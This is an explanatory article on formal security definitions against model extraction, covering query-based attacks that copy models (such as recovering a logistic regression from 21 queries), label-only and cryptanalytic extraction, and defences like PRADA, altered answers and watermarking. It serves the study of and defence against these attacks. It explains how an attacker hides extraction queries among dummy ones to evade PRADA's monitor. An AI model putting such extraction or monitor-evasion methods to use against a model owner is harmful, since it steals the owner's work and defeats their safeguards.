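# Formal definitions of security against model extraction

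## Model extraction and the parts of a security definition

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by using its answers. The model's owner runs it as a service that takes inputs from customers, such as loan applications or photographs, and returns predictions. An attacker is a customer who collects these predictions and uses them to build a copy, a second model that behaves like the first. The attacker never sees the owner's files and learns about the model only through the interface, which consists of what users may send to the service and what it returns.

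*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) founded the study of model extraction. At the time, Google and BigML hosted models for others and let the owners charge for each prediction. Anyone with a copy of a model can stop paying for its predictions, so the owner loses that income. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter can also test messages against it in private. Some attacks on the training data need fewer queries if the attacker copies the model first. One model in the paper recognised the faces of 40 people, and an earlier attack would have needed around 800,000 queries to reconstruct all 40 faces. Copying the model took 41,216 queries, and the reconstruction then ran on the copy with no further queries to the original.

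Researchers have since published many attacks and defences, but they have not agreed on what it would mean for a defence to work. The defences range from altering the model's answers to watching for suspicious customers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, judge that current theory is not enough to quantify how extractable a model fundamentally is.

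### A lender's model in 21 queries

Consider a lender that scores loan applications with a logistic regression, a simple and very common kind of model. An application is a list x of 20 numbers: income, existing debt, years at the current address and so on. The model consists of 20 weights w₁, …, w₂₀, one for each feature, and a constant β, the intercept. It turns an application into a probability of repayment p:

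p = σ(w·x + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here w·x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the service returns p exactly.

The attacker has 21 unknowns to find, and p depends on them through an exponential, which looks like trouble. But σ has an inverse. Applying it to both sides gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β

The attacker chose x and received p, so the left side is a known number and the right side is linear in the unknowns. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation, and 21 suitable answers determine the model.

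The easiest inputs to work with are the all-zero application and the 20 applications that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Say the all-zero application scores 0.20. Then β = ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.386. If setting only the first feature to 1 raises the score to 0.35, then w₁ + β = ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.619, so w₁ = 0.767. Nineteen more queries give the other weights. If the lender rejects such odd applications, random ones will do with high probability. The requirement is that the 21 lists, each with a 1 appended for the intercept, be linearly independent: none of them may be a weighted sum of the others. (The original paper puts this condition on the inputs themselves, which 21 lists of 20 numbers cannot satisfy. The appended 1 repairs it.)

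Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic regressions they had trained on public data sets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Each copy made the same decision as the original on every input they tested, and the probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. At the time, Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so the 21 answers needed to copy the lender's model would have cost about a fifth of a cent. The number of answers, and so the price, would be the same whether the lender had trained its model on a thousand past loans or a million.

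The lender can reveal less by returning only "approve" or "decline", but an attacker can still extract the model with an older method, which Lowd and Meek devised for linear classifiers such as spam filters. The attacker searches along lines between approved and declined applications for points on the boundary, and reconstructs the boundary from them. On the same kind of model, this took about 2,050 queries on average, some 50 times as many as before, which would cost 20 cents at Amazon's price. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, put the cost for most linear classifiers at nine cents, also using only labels.

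The lender that answers only "approve" or "decline" has made the attack 50 times more expensive, but the attack still costs less than a postage stamp. We can't say whether the lender is secure without a definition of security. The 2016 paper offered two ways to measure how closely a copy matches its original, but, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues pointed out, it did not formalise model extraction.

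### Encryption as a game

Cryptographers faced the same difficulty in the 1980s. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, observed that nobody can discuss whether a cryptosystem is secure before defining security rigorously, and counted three very different formal definitions available at the time. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, wanted an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and holds the encrypted message to obtain no information about the original text. That aim was easy to put in words, but "no information" was hard to define formally.

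One way to make it precise is a security game. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, sets out the version for public-key encryption, where anyone may encrypt but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. The attacker plays against a challenger, who runs the scheme honestly:

1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker picks two messages, m₀ and m₁.
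3. The challenger tosses a fair coin b, encrypts m₀ or m₁ accordingly, and hands over the result.
4. The attacker guesses b.

Guessing blindly succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is |Pr[the guess is right] − 1/2|. The scheme is secure if every attacker who runs in polynomial time has a negligible advantage. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter n, a number the designer can increase, such as the key length. Negligible means the advantage eventually drops below the inverse of every polynomial in n as n grows. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not.

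A public-key scheme that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext is not secure in this game, however hard it may be to decrypt. The attacker can encrypt m₀ with the public key, compare the result with the challenger's ciphertext, and learn b with certainty. Secure public-key encryption must therefore be randomized.

### The same parts for the lender

In the encryption game, the attacker sees a public key and one encrypted message. For the lender, the interface is a commercial choice. In 2016, Amazon returned probabilities with 16 significant digits and BigML returned them with five decimal places. Some services also accepted inputs with missing features. Tramèr and colleagues copied a decision tree, a model made of nested questions, that had been trained on tax data. They needed 101,057 queries when they had to fill in every feature and 29,609 when they could leave some out.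 A security definition has to specify the interface to distinguish between these two services.

The attacker's resources must be specified just as carefully. The encryption game limits only running time, but an attacker on a prediction service also has a query budget, the total number of calls they may make, and a data budget, the number of distinct inputs they have available to send. Zhao and colleagues add computing power and prior knowledge, such as knowing what type of model the owner uses. If the lender allows each customer 20 queries, no single customer can determine all 21 unknowns. The lender can then truthfully say that its exact weights are safe from any one customer, but two customers who share their answers can recover them all.

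A security definition also needs a winning condition, which states what counts as a successful attack. The encryption attacker wins by guessing the bit b correctly. For an attacker copying the lender's model, winning might mean recovering the exact weights, reaching the same decision on 99% of applicants, or just predicting repayment as well as the original does. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) argues that a defender has to identify which type of extraction to prevent before trying to prevent it.

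The baseline is what the attacker could achieve anyway. For encryption it is one half, because an attacker can guess a coin flip correctly half the time. The lender has no equally simple baseline. If it approves 90% of applicants, a "copy" that approves everybody agrees with it 90% of the time and needs no queries. Shoup allows for this by letting the target probability in a game be 0, 1/2, or the probability of some event in a different game, in which the same attacker faces a different challenger. For model extraction, the second game would have no service, or a weaker one.

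The last part is the bound on the advantage. A complete claim about the lender might be that no attacker with 1,000 queries and a day of computing reaches 99% agreement with a probability more than 0.01 above that of an attacker with no queries. The numbers are invented, but somebody could prove or refute a claim of that form. It uses concrete figures where the cryptographer would write "polynomial" and "negligible", and that may be unavoidable. A designer can lengthen a key until attacks become infeasible while honest use still takes little computing, but the lender's model has 20 features and nothing about it can be increased to the same effect.

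An encryption scheme must also give back the original message when it is decrypted. Without this requirement, a scheme that destroyed every message would be perfectly secure. Similarly, a lender that answered every application with 0.5 would be safe from copying, but its answers would be useless.

### The simulator

A second style of definition uses an algorithm as the baseline. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) starts with a problem in the phrase "nothing is learned". An eavesdropper may already know that a message is in English, and still knowing this after seeing the encrypted text doesn't mean the encryption is broken. The encryption fails only if the eavesdropper learns something new from the encrypted text.

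So the definition compares two worlds. In the real one, an attacker A sees the encrypted message, its length and any side information, and tries to work out some fact about the text, say whether it mentions a loan. In the ideal one, an algorithm A′ has the length and the side information but no encrypted message. The scheme is semantically secure if for every efficient A there is an efficient A′ that does almost as well:

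Pr[A finds the fact] < Pr[A′ finds the fact] + a negligible amount

A′ can keep up with A by creating a stand-in for the encrypted message that only A has seen. A′ generates its own key, encrypts a string of zeros as long as the real message, runs A on the result, and outputs whatever A outputs. If A did noticeably better with the real message than with the zeros, A could be used to tell the two encryptions apart, which no attacker can do in a scheme that passes the game. A′ is the simulator, and its success means that A could have produced its findings without the encrypted message.

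For encryption, game-based and simulation-based definitions are equivalent, as Shoup notes, so a proof can use whichever is more convenient. A game-based definition bounds the attacker's chance of succeeding at one particular task, while a simulation-based definition explicitly lists what the attacker may learn, as the simulator's input. In encryption, that list contains only the message length and the side information.

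### Learning from examples and from queries

Researchers studied the attacker's task in theory long before anyone sold predictions. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) asked which functions a machine can learn in polynomial time when it receives random examples and can also ask questions about inputs it chooses.

Learning from random examples goes by the name of PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". In the form that Chandrasekaran and colleagues use, there is an unknown target function f from a known class, such as all linear classifiers, and an unknown distribution D over inputs. The learner receives inputs drawn from D together with their correct answers, and outputs a guess g. It succeeds as a PAC learner for the class if, for every such f and D and for any ε and δ between 0 and 1, enough examples ensure that

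Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x) for x drawn from D] ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ

"Approximately" means that the guess may be wrong on a small share of inputs, at most ε. "Probably" means that the learner may fail, with probability at most δ, because the examples will occasionally be unrepresentative.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines a membership query as one in which the learner chooses an input and receives a single bit indicating whether it belongs to the target set. For the lender, a random example is a real application whose outcome the attacker happens to know, and a membership query is an application that the attacker made up.

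Membership queries can be much more powerful than random examples. Suppose that 19 of the lender's features are held fixed, only income varies, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the lender approves everyone above some threshold. With membership queries, the attacker can use binary search, asking about 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer. Ten queries locate the threshold to within a thousandth. With random examples, the attacker needs about a thousand, because only an example that lands close to the threshold can narrow it down that far. In general, locating the threshold to within ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) membership queries, or roughly 1/ε random examples.

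Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that membership queries are the right model of an attacker, who can send any input, including ones that no real customer would. Since those inputs need not come from D, error under D is no longer the natural measure of success, and the definition must use another, such as disagreement on uniformly random inputs or the distance between two sets of weights. Many services also reveal more than membership queries assume. An exact probability gives the attacker an equation, while a label gives only one bit, which is why the attack at the start needed only 21 answers and the label-only attack took thousands.

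Valiant also noted that learning is closely related to encryption. If a cipher is secure against an attacker who can request the encryption of any message, then nobody can efficiently learn the encryption function from its outputs, even approximately. So if such ciphers exist, some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to copy. It doesn't follow that a model worth selling can be one of them.

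In practice, most attackers train a new model on the old one's outputs instead of solving equations. This is called distillation, and it began as an ordinary engineering tool. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces it to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large group of models. Hinton and colleagues gave the method its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), where the small model learns from the large one's full set of probabilities and not only from its top answer. In their speech-recognition experiment, a model trained on all the data classified 58.9% of test frames (short slices of sound) correctly. A model trained on 3% of the data with plain labels classified 44.5% correctly. Accuracy rose to 57.0% when the model was trained on the same 3% with the probabilities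 of a model that had seen all the data.

An attacker who distils someone else's model may send the same queries as an owner who distils their own to make it cheaper to run. The two usually differ in what data they hold. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates attackers who know the owner's training data, or have a substitute for it, from attackers who have neither and must invent inputs, using the model's answers to improve each new round of inputs.

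## How defences came to be built without an agreed definition

Researchers have proposed four kinds of defence against model extraction. They judge these defences mostly by running a selection of known attacks and seeing which attacks fail.

### Four kinds of defence

The lender could inspect the queries it receives and try to recognise attackers, which is called an observational defence. For example, a customer who sends an all-zero application and then 20 applications with a single 1 in each is probably trying to extract the model. When the defence flags a customer, the lender can close the account.

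The lender could also alter its answers, which some researchers call prediction poisoning. Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, for instance, returns wrong predictions for inputs that look unlike the model's training data. As Zhao and colleagues explain, this assumes that honest customers mostly send normal inputs, while attackers often have to use unusual ones. Antidistillation sampling, a more recent method, alters the text a language model writes.

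The lender can also make it harder to send many queries. It can cap the number per customer, or it can follow Dziedzic and colleagues and make the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. Both methods also burden honest customers who need a lot of predictions.

Or the lender could let the copying happen and prove ownership afterwards. It might watermark its model by training it to give peculiar answers to a few secret inputs. A rival's model that gives the same answers is probably a copy. Jia and colleagues tie the watermark closely to the model's ordinary behaviour, so that an attacker who removes it also damages the copy. Fingerprinting instead uses quirks the model already has, such as its decisions on borderline cases. Both methods require the owner to find the copy and query it, so they are of little use against a spammer who runs a copied filter in private.

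Zhao and colleagues list the measures researchers use to evaluate these defences. The defence success rate is the share of attacks that fail to reach a chosen level of task accuracy or fidelity. Task accuracy is how often the copy gives the correct answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. For an observational defence, researchers count the attacks it catches and the honest customers it accuses. They also measure utility loss, or how much the defence worsens the service, and sometimes test the defence against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it.

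All of these scores except utility loss and the number of honest customers accused depend on which attacks the researchers chose to run. If the lender's defence stops nine out of ten attacks, its success rate is 90%, but any competent attacker will use the tenth. A security definition would cover every attacker with a given budget, including those using unpublished methods.

### PRADA and the attackers of 2018

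In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) introduced what they believed was the first general method for detecting the extraction of neural networks. Attackers at the time typically had few real images to send, so they made more by changing images they had already used, each by a fixed amount. *PRADA* detects this by measuring how far each new image lies from the nearest earlier one. An ordinary customer's distances form something close to a bell curve, while an attacker's cluster at a few values.

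PRADA checks each customer for this pattern:

1. For each new query, it finds the distance to the nearest stored query that the model put in the same class.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean.
3. It computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, a number between 0 and 1 that is low when the distances don't fit a normal distribution.
4. It raises an alarm if W is below a threshold δ, which the owner chooses.

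Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a model that reads handwritten digits and another that recognises traffic signs. PRADA detected an attack by Papernot and colleagues after 120 queries to the digit model and 430 to the sign model. It detected one of the 2016 attacks by Tramèr and colleagues after a little over 5,000 queries to either model. With δ at 0.96 for digits and 0.87 for signs, no simulated honest customer triggered an alarm. Juuti and colleagues write in their abstract that PRADA "can detect all prior model extraction attacks with no false positives".

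The word "prior" excludes two new attacks that Juuti and colleagues had also devised. At δ = 0.87, PRADA missed one of them on the traffic signs. At δ = 0.94, it caught that attack but also raised many false alarms about a simulated self-driving car, which sends repeated pictures of the same sign as it drives closer. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

They also estimated how many extra queries an adaptive attacker would need to evade PRADA. The attacker can hide the suspicious queries among dummy ones, chosen to restore the bell curve. An attack of 1,600 queries on the digit model needed 14,274 dummies. Across all the attacks they tried, evasion multiplied the number of queries by between 4 and 11. At Amazon's 2016 price, the attack on the digit model would still have cost only $1.59, up from 16 cents.

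A later attack, KnockoffNets, sends ordinary pictures of unrelated things instead of modified images. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, simulates this by sending pictures of clothing to a digit-recognition model. These pictures have not been altered by a fixed step, so the distances between them look much like those between an honest customer's pictures, and the paper concludes that PRADA is unsuitable against KnockoffNets and similar attacks. In the terms of a security definition, PRADA had assumed that the attacker has a small data budget. Juuti and colleagues said that attackers of the day had few natural images, but they presented this as a description of existing attacks, whereas a formal claim would have had to list it as a condition.

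### Altered answers and the attacker who ignores them

Defences that alter answers have a similar history. In 2019, Lee and colleagues proposed lowering high confidence scores without changing the decision. The lender might report 0.60 for an applicant whose true score is 0.97, which misleads the attacker but still gets the applicant the loan.

But the attacker can ignore the number and use only the decision. A defence that never changes a decision therefore can't protect the lender better than answering only "approve" or "decline", and an attacker can copy the lender's model from those answers for about 20 cents. *D-ADD* reports that such defences give almost no protection against attackers who use only labels. The numbers may matter little even for neural networks, since Juuti and colleagues found that giving the attacker probabilities instead of labels barely changed how often the copy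 agreed with the original.

In *Model Privacy*, Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) tested two of these older defences on a hate-speech detector trained on more than 100,000 labelled comments. With no defence, an attacker could build a copy with 90% of the original's performance for $10, assuming a price of one cent per query. Lee and colleagues' method made no real difference. Kariyappa and Qureshi's method of giving wrong answers helped a little, but it helped less when the attacker had many queries or drew sentences from the detector's own training collection. The weaker protection against training sentences is to be expected, since they don't look strange.

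Wang and colleagues' own defence did much better. It pushes every answer towards the class most common among the customer's queries, and the resulting copies put most sentences in the same class. However, the experiment only tested attackers who trained on the altered answers as they received them. The defence adds the same constant to the log-odds of every answer, so an attacker who knew about it could label some sentences by hand, estimate the constant and try to subtract it.

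### Complaints about the missing foundation

In *Covert Learning* (2021), the cryptographers Canetti and Karchmer describe the contest over query monitoring as a cat-and-mouse game in which "no rigorous guarantees have been obtained" for either side. Wang and colleagues find that existing studies are often heuristic and lack a standard criterion for judging attacks and defences. *MISLEADER* (2025), which presents a defence that trains several distilled models, calls a formal foundation essential for measuring how well defences work.

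All three papers offer some of the theory they find missing, so they have a reason to stress the gap. Surveys have less reason to do so, but they describe the same gap. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, reviewed more than 100 papers and found that many defences can be fooled or work only under specific conditions. They knew of no comprehensive comparison of defences. They also found inconsistent terminology, with five other names for fidelity and eleven for the copy. Two years later, Zhao and colleagues called for certifiable bounds on the probability that an extraction succeeds, which would hold against any attack within stated constraints.

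Formal definitions do exist, though. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that to their knowledge it was "the first work that formally defines model stealing attacks and defenses". Canetti and Karchmer had already traced the start of formal work to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, whose paper came out in 2018 and appeared at a conference in 2020. *Covert Learning* itself formally defines a learner whose queries are useless to anyone watching. Wang and colleagues' claim is easier to defend if it means that they were the first to measure attacks and defences in one framework. Zhao and colleagues also credit two individual defences, ModelGuard and QUEEN, with theoretical guarantees. But the people who build defences still don't share a definition that would let them compare a result about one defence with a result about another.

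### Attacks that cannot be compared

If defences are only as good as the attacks they have faced, it matters whether anyone can tell which attacks are strong. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) tried to find out for image classifiers, the most studied target, in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*. They collected 47 papers and recorded what each attacker knew and could do. They had to infer most of this from the experiments, because few papers stated it explicitly and some stated one set of assumptions but tested another.

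The attackers differed widely. Some had images from the same source as the owner's training data, some had images of similar or unrelated things, and some had no real images. Some received probabilities and others only labels. The papers also differed in whether they reported task accuracy, fidelity or both. Only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with one another, and a quarter of the possible set-ups had appeared in just one or two papers.

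Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained three image classifiers and attacked each in 180 ways, varying the attacker's data, query budget, type of model and method of choosing queries. Earlier papers had reached contradictory conclusions about which of these factors matter.

Copies reproduced the original's correct answers much better than its mistakes, so strong attackers could copy a more accurate original with higher fidelity. A team that tests its defence on a classifier that is right 92% of the time may therefore report lower fidelity, and so apparently better protection, than a team whose classifier is right 97% of the time, even if neither defence has any effect.

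The study also included an attack that used only artificial images. It performed about as well as earlier attacks of that type but used a hundredth as many queries. The earlier attacks usually needed millions of queries, so an owner who had set a query cap just below that number would have set it far too high to stop the new one.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

In 2026, model extraction became the subject of public accusations. In February, an Anthropic report on distillation campaigns against its models named the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September, the US government issued an advisory on distillation. How much a company gains from such a campaign depends on how good its own models would have been without the answers from Anthropic's models.

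### Why no definition has caught on

The literature contains more complaints about the gap than explanations of it, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Discouraging theorems may be part of the explanation, but they can't account for the lack of a definition behind the early defences, because PRADA was already three years old when *Covert Learning* appeared. In that paper, Canetti and Karchmer showed that for some kinds of model, an attacker can disguise queries so that no efficient monitor learns anything useful from them, provided that a well-known cryptographic problem is hard. Karchmer later proved a theorem about the limits of observational defences.

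The field's experimental habits are a more plausible explanation for the missing definition. Zhao and colleagues say that current defences rely largely on tests against specific attacks, and the history of PRADA supports this. But this reliance may be as much a consequence of the missing definition as a cause, because without a definition researchers cannot prove that a defence is secure and can do little except test it against attacks.

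Security is also harder to define for a service whose answers have to be useful, because the definition has to say how much utility loss is acceptable. Wang and colleagues wrote a definition despite this complication.

The literature gives firmer support to the attacker's unknown prior knowledge as an explanation. The 47 attack papers differ in the data they assume the attacker has, from the same kind as the owner's to none. Oliynyk and colleagues add that previous work had overlooked that an attacker can start from a public model already trained on similar images. A bound that holds for an attacker who starts from nothing may fail for one who starts from such a model.

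The best-documented obstacle to an agreed definition is disagreement about the attacker's goal. Wang and colleagues let the attacker and the owner measure success differently, because an attacker may want a language model for a single task while its owner wants to protect all of it. Juuti and colleagues considered one attacker who wants a copy that agrees with the original and another who wants to use the copy to craft adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool the original. In their traffic-sign experiments, altering the attacker's images by larger steps made the copy better for crafting adversarial examples but worse at agreeing with the original.

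## What counts as a copied model

Jagielski and Papernot connect task accuracy with commercial theft, and fidelity with reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to prepare another attack. A rival company that wants to sell a copied spam filter would rather have a copy without the original's mistakes, while a spammer who tests messages against the copy needs it to make the same mistakes.

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, arrange the possible goals from the most demanding to the least. Write f for the original and g for the copy:

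- **Exact recovery:** g has the same architecture as f (the arrangement of its parts) and the same weights.
- **Functional equivalence:** g(x) = f(x) for every possible input x.
- **Fidelity:** the attacker maximises Pr[g(x) agrees with f(x)], for x drawn from a chosen distribution D.
- **Task accuracy:** the attacker maximises Pr[g(x) = y], where y is the true answer for x and the pair (x, y) comes from the real task.

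Jagielski and colleagues count two answers as agreeing when their most likely labels match. Fidelity and task accuracy are scores, but a security game needs a threshold for winning. One possible winning condition is "g agrees with f on at least 99% of applications drawn from D", where whoever defines the game has to choose both the 99% threshold and the distribution D.

### Why queries cannot settle the weights

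Exact recovery sounds like the natural meaning of theft, but for most neural networks it is impossible. A typical network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result on if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the lender switches to such a network, and one neuron computes

h = max(0, 2·income − 3·debt + 1)

and then adds 4h to the applicant's score. Multiply everything inside the neuron by 10 and it outputs 10h. Change the 4 to 0.4 and the score is the same as before, for every applicant. Any positive factor works as well as 10, so infinitely many sets of weights give identical answers.

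Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion possible orders. The owner could even add a neuron that never contributes to the output. An attacker who sees only the outputs can at best find the family of networks to which the original belongs, so Jagielski and colleagues treat exact recovery as a straw man.

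The lender's logistic regression is an exception, because it has no hidden neurons to rescale or reorder. When the service returned exact probabilities, 21 answers were enough to determine every weight. But if the lender returns only decisions, approving everyone whose probability exceeds one half, then doubling all the weights and the intercept changes no decision, even though it raises one applicant's probability from 0.60 to 0.69. The attacker can't tell which version is right, however many queries they make. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in neural networks that return only labels. The owner can multiply all the final scores by a positive number, or add the same amount to each, without changing a label. So the f(x) in a definition has to mean the answer that the interface returns, not a score that the service computes but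 doesn't return.

Researchers who compare weights first put both networks into a standard form. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) scale the incoming weights of each hidden neuron to length one and then match up the neurons. This is a fair test of whether the weights have been recovered, but a copy can fail it even if its answers closely agree with the original's. When Biswas and colleagues withheld the original's weights from one stage of their experiment, the copy had more weights with the wrong sign, yet its predictions still agreed closely with the original's.

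### Two accurate models that disagree

Suppose the lender's model and the copy are each right about 900 of 1,000 applicants. If both make their 100 mistakes on the same people, the models agree on all 1,000. If they make them on different people, the models disagree on 200 and agree on 800. If the mistakes are independent, both models are wrong about 10 people on average, and they agree on about 820. A copy that agrees on only 800 is as accurate as the original, but an attacker who produced it would lose any contest that required 95% fidelity.

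A copy with high fidelity must be about as accurate as the original. If the two agree on 99% of a set of applicants, their accuracies on that set differ by at most one percentage point. So if the original is 90% accurate, a proof that no attacker gets above 85% accuracy also shows that none gets above 95% fidelity. But a proof that no attacker gets above 80% fidelity would not rule out a copy that is right 90% of the time, which would be good enough for the rival company.

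Jagielski and colleagues measured how closely accurate copies match the original in practice. They trained copies of a model that classifies clothing photographs, giving the attacker every advantage, including the original's training images. The original was right about 90% of the time, and the copies agreed with it on 93.4% of test images. Even copies trained with the same random choices reached only 93.7%, because graphics processors do not repeat their calculations exactly. This attack would therefore count as a failure under a 95% fidelity threshold.

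The same copies agreed with the original on 67.1% of adversarial examples and on 60.2% of images made of random pixels, so whether they count as faithful depends heavily on D. The rival company cares about ordinary messages, and their distribution is a suitable D. The spammer cares about messages altered to get past the filter, so D should contain those.

### Nearly the same answer on nearly every input

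Computers round their numbers, so even an excellent copy will rarely return exactly the same scores as the original. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, allow for this with two tolerances. They call f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for x drawn from S] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the error allowed in an answer, and δ is the share of inputs on which the error may be larger. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the copy's score must be within one percentage point of the lender's for 99.9% of applications. The decisions can still differ. If the lender scores an applicant at 0.502 and the copy scores them at 0.497, the copy meets the tolerance but declines them when the lender approves them.

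Later papers use the term "functional equivalence" for different conditions. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) divides the error by f(x), so its ε is a relative error. Ito and colleagues work with labels and require Pr[g(x) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − ε under a stated distribution. Their ε limits the share of inputs on which the labels may differ, as δ did in the older definition. This version of functional equivalence therefore requires fidelity of at least 1 − ε.

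The choice of S can also make a strict-looking condition weak. For a network that reads handwritten digits, Carlini and colleagues let S contain every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Nearly all of these images look like television static. Real digits make up far less than a billionth of S, so a copy could satisfy the condition with δ = 10⁻⁹ and still misread every handwritten digit. Carlini and colleagues also report the worst-case error, with δ = 0, which excludes this possibility.

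### Hardness results and the referee

Jagielski and colleagues proved that copying some networks to functional equivalence takes impractically many queries. Their examples output zero everywhere except inside one small box of inputs, which the attacker must find to copy the network. If the box is defined by k features, and each feature can take p values, the box could be in p^k places. A query that returns zero rules out only one of them. The attacker therefore needs on the order of p^k queries in the worst case, although the network is only 3k neurons wide and two layers deep. An 8-bit pixel takes 256 values, so ten pixels give 2⁸⁰ possible boxes, or about 10²⁴.

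This gives an owner less protection than it seems to. A copy that always outputs zero is wrong only inside the box, so it has almost perfect fidelity on uniformly random inputs without any queries. An owner could also add a hidden box to an ordinary model. No attacker could then expect to achieve perfect functional equivalence, so the owner could truthfully claim security under a definition that required it, even though attackers could still make copies as useful as before.

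They also proved that testing whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even for someone who has the weights of both. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows an efficient method for solving any NP-hard problem. The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target T. One network always outputs zero. The other takes a 0 or 1 for each number on the list, adds up the numbers marked 1, and outputs something other than zero only when the total is T. The networks are equivalent exactly when no selection adds up to T. Testing this by trying every selection would take up to 2¹⁰⁰ checks for a list of 100 numbers.

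In a security game where winning means functional equivalence, the winning condition is well defined, since the two networks either agree on every input or they don't. But no referee could apply it efficiently to every pair of networks, even with both networks available to run at will. A single input on which they differ proves that the attacker lost. If the referee searches for such an input and doesn't find one, the attacker may have won or the referee may have searched in the wrong places.

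Deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in the worst case, but some pairs are easy to check. If the weights match once both networks are in standard form, the referee can award the win immediately. This check never accepts a network that isn't equivalent, but it may miss equivalent copies whose weights differ in less obvious ways.

If the winning condition allows the networks to disagree on a small share δ of inputs, the referee can check it by drawing inputs at random from D and comparing the answers. After about 3,000 inputs with no disagreement, the referee can conclude with 95% confidence that the networks disagree on less than 0.1% of inputs drawn from D. Confirming δ = 10⁻⁹ this way would take about three billion inputs, and confirming δ = 0 would require testing every possible input. A winning condition meant for testing should therefore specify a distribution and a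 δ that isn't too small.

### Network sizes and query counts by 2026

Cryptographers have nevertheless come close to functional equivalence for small networks. In the experiments below, the attacker knew the architecture and could send any numbers as inputs, including ones unlike real data. "Parameters" refers to the weights and the constants added to each neuron's sum.

| Work | Answers returned | Network | Queries | Result |
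|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Raw scores | 1 hidden layer, 100,000 parameters | 1.2 million | Same label on 99.98% of test images |
| Carlini and colleagues | Raw scores | 1 hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | 3.0 million | Error of at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Carlini and colleagues | Raw scores | 2 hidden layers, 4,020 parameters | 370,000 | Error of at most 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 4 hidden layers, about 13,500 parameters | 5.3 billion | Same label on 98.5% and 100% of random inputs (two networks) |
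| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 6 hidden layers, about 14,100 parameters | 106 billion | Same label on 99.9% and 99.7% of random inputs (two networks) |

Liu and colleagues report that earlier attacks, even with access to raw scores, generally could not get past the third hidden layer. Their own attack copied networks with eight layers of eight neurons, and the copies had a relative error of at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space.

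Extraction is harder when the attacker sees only labels. Carlini and four colleagues published a label-only method in 2025 that was supposed to run in polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argued in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that it does not always do so. Some neurons are almost always active, and the attacker may need an input that switches one off. Finding such an input becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They proposed a way around the problem, and the 2026 results in the table build on it. Ito and colleagues describe these results as the first complete extractions of trained deep networks from labels alone. The agreement figures were measured on random noise, so they do not directly measure how often the copies would agree with the originals on real pictures.

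At Amazon's 2016 price, copying the four-layer network would cost about $530,000 and the six-layer network more than $10 million. Carlini and colleagues' 3 million queries would cost $300. The networks differ, so the gap is not entirely due to the attacker seeing only labels. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer comparison for the image-processing layers of LeNet-5, a small, old image classifier. An attack that used raw scores took about 164 million queries, while the paper's label-only attack took 2.1 billion, about 13 times as many.

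Attackers who only want task accuracy can succeed with far fewer queries than those who want functional equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of small colour photographs using 4,000 queries and unlabelled photographs from the original's training set. The copy was 93.3% accurate, compared with 95.75% for the original. A cap of a million queries could therefore stop every known functional-equivalence attack on some deep network without stopping a rival who only wants an accurate classifier.

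### Stealing part of a model

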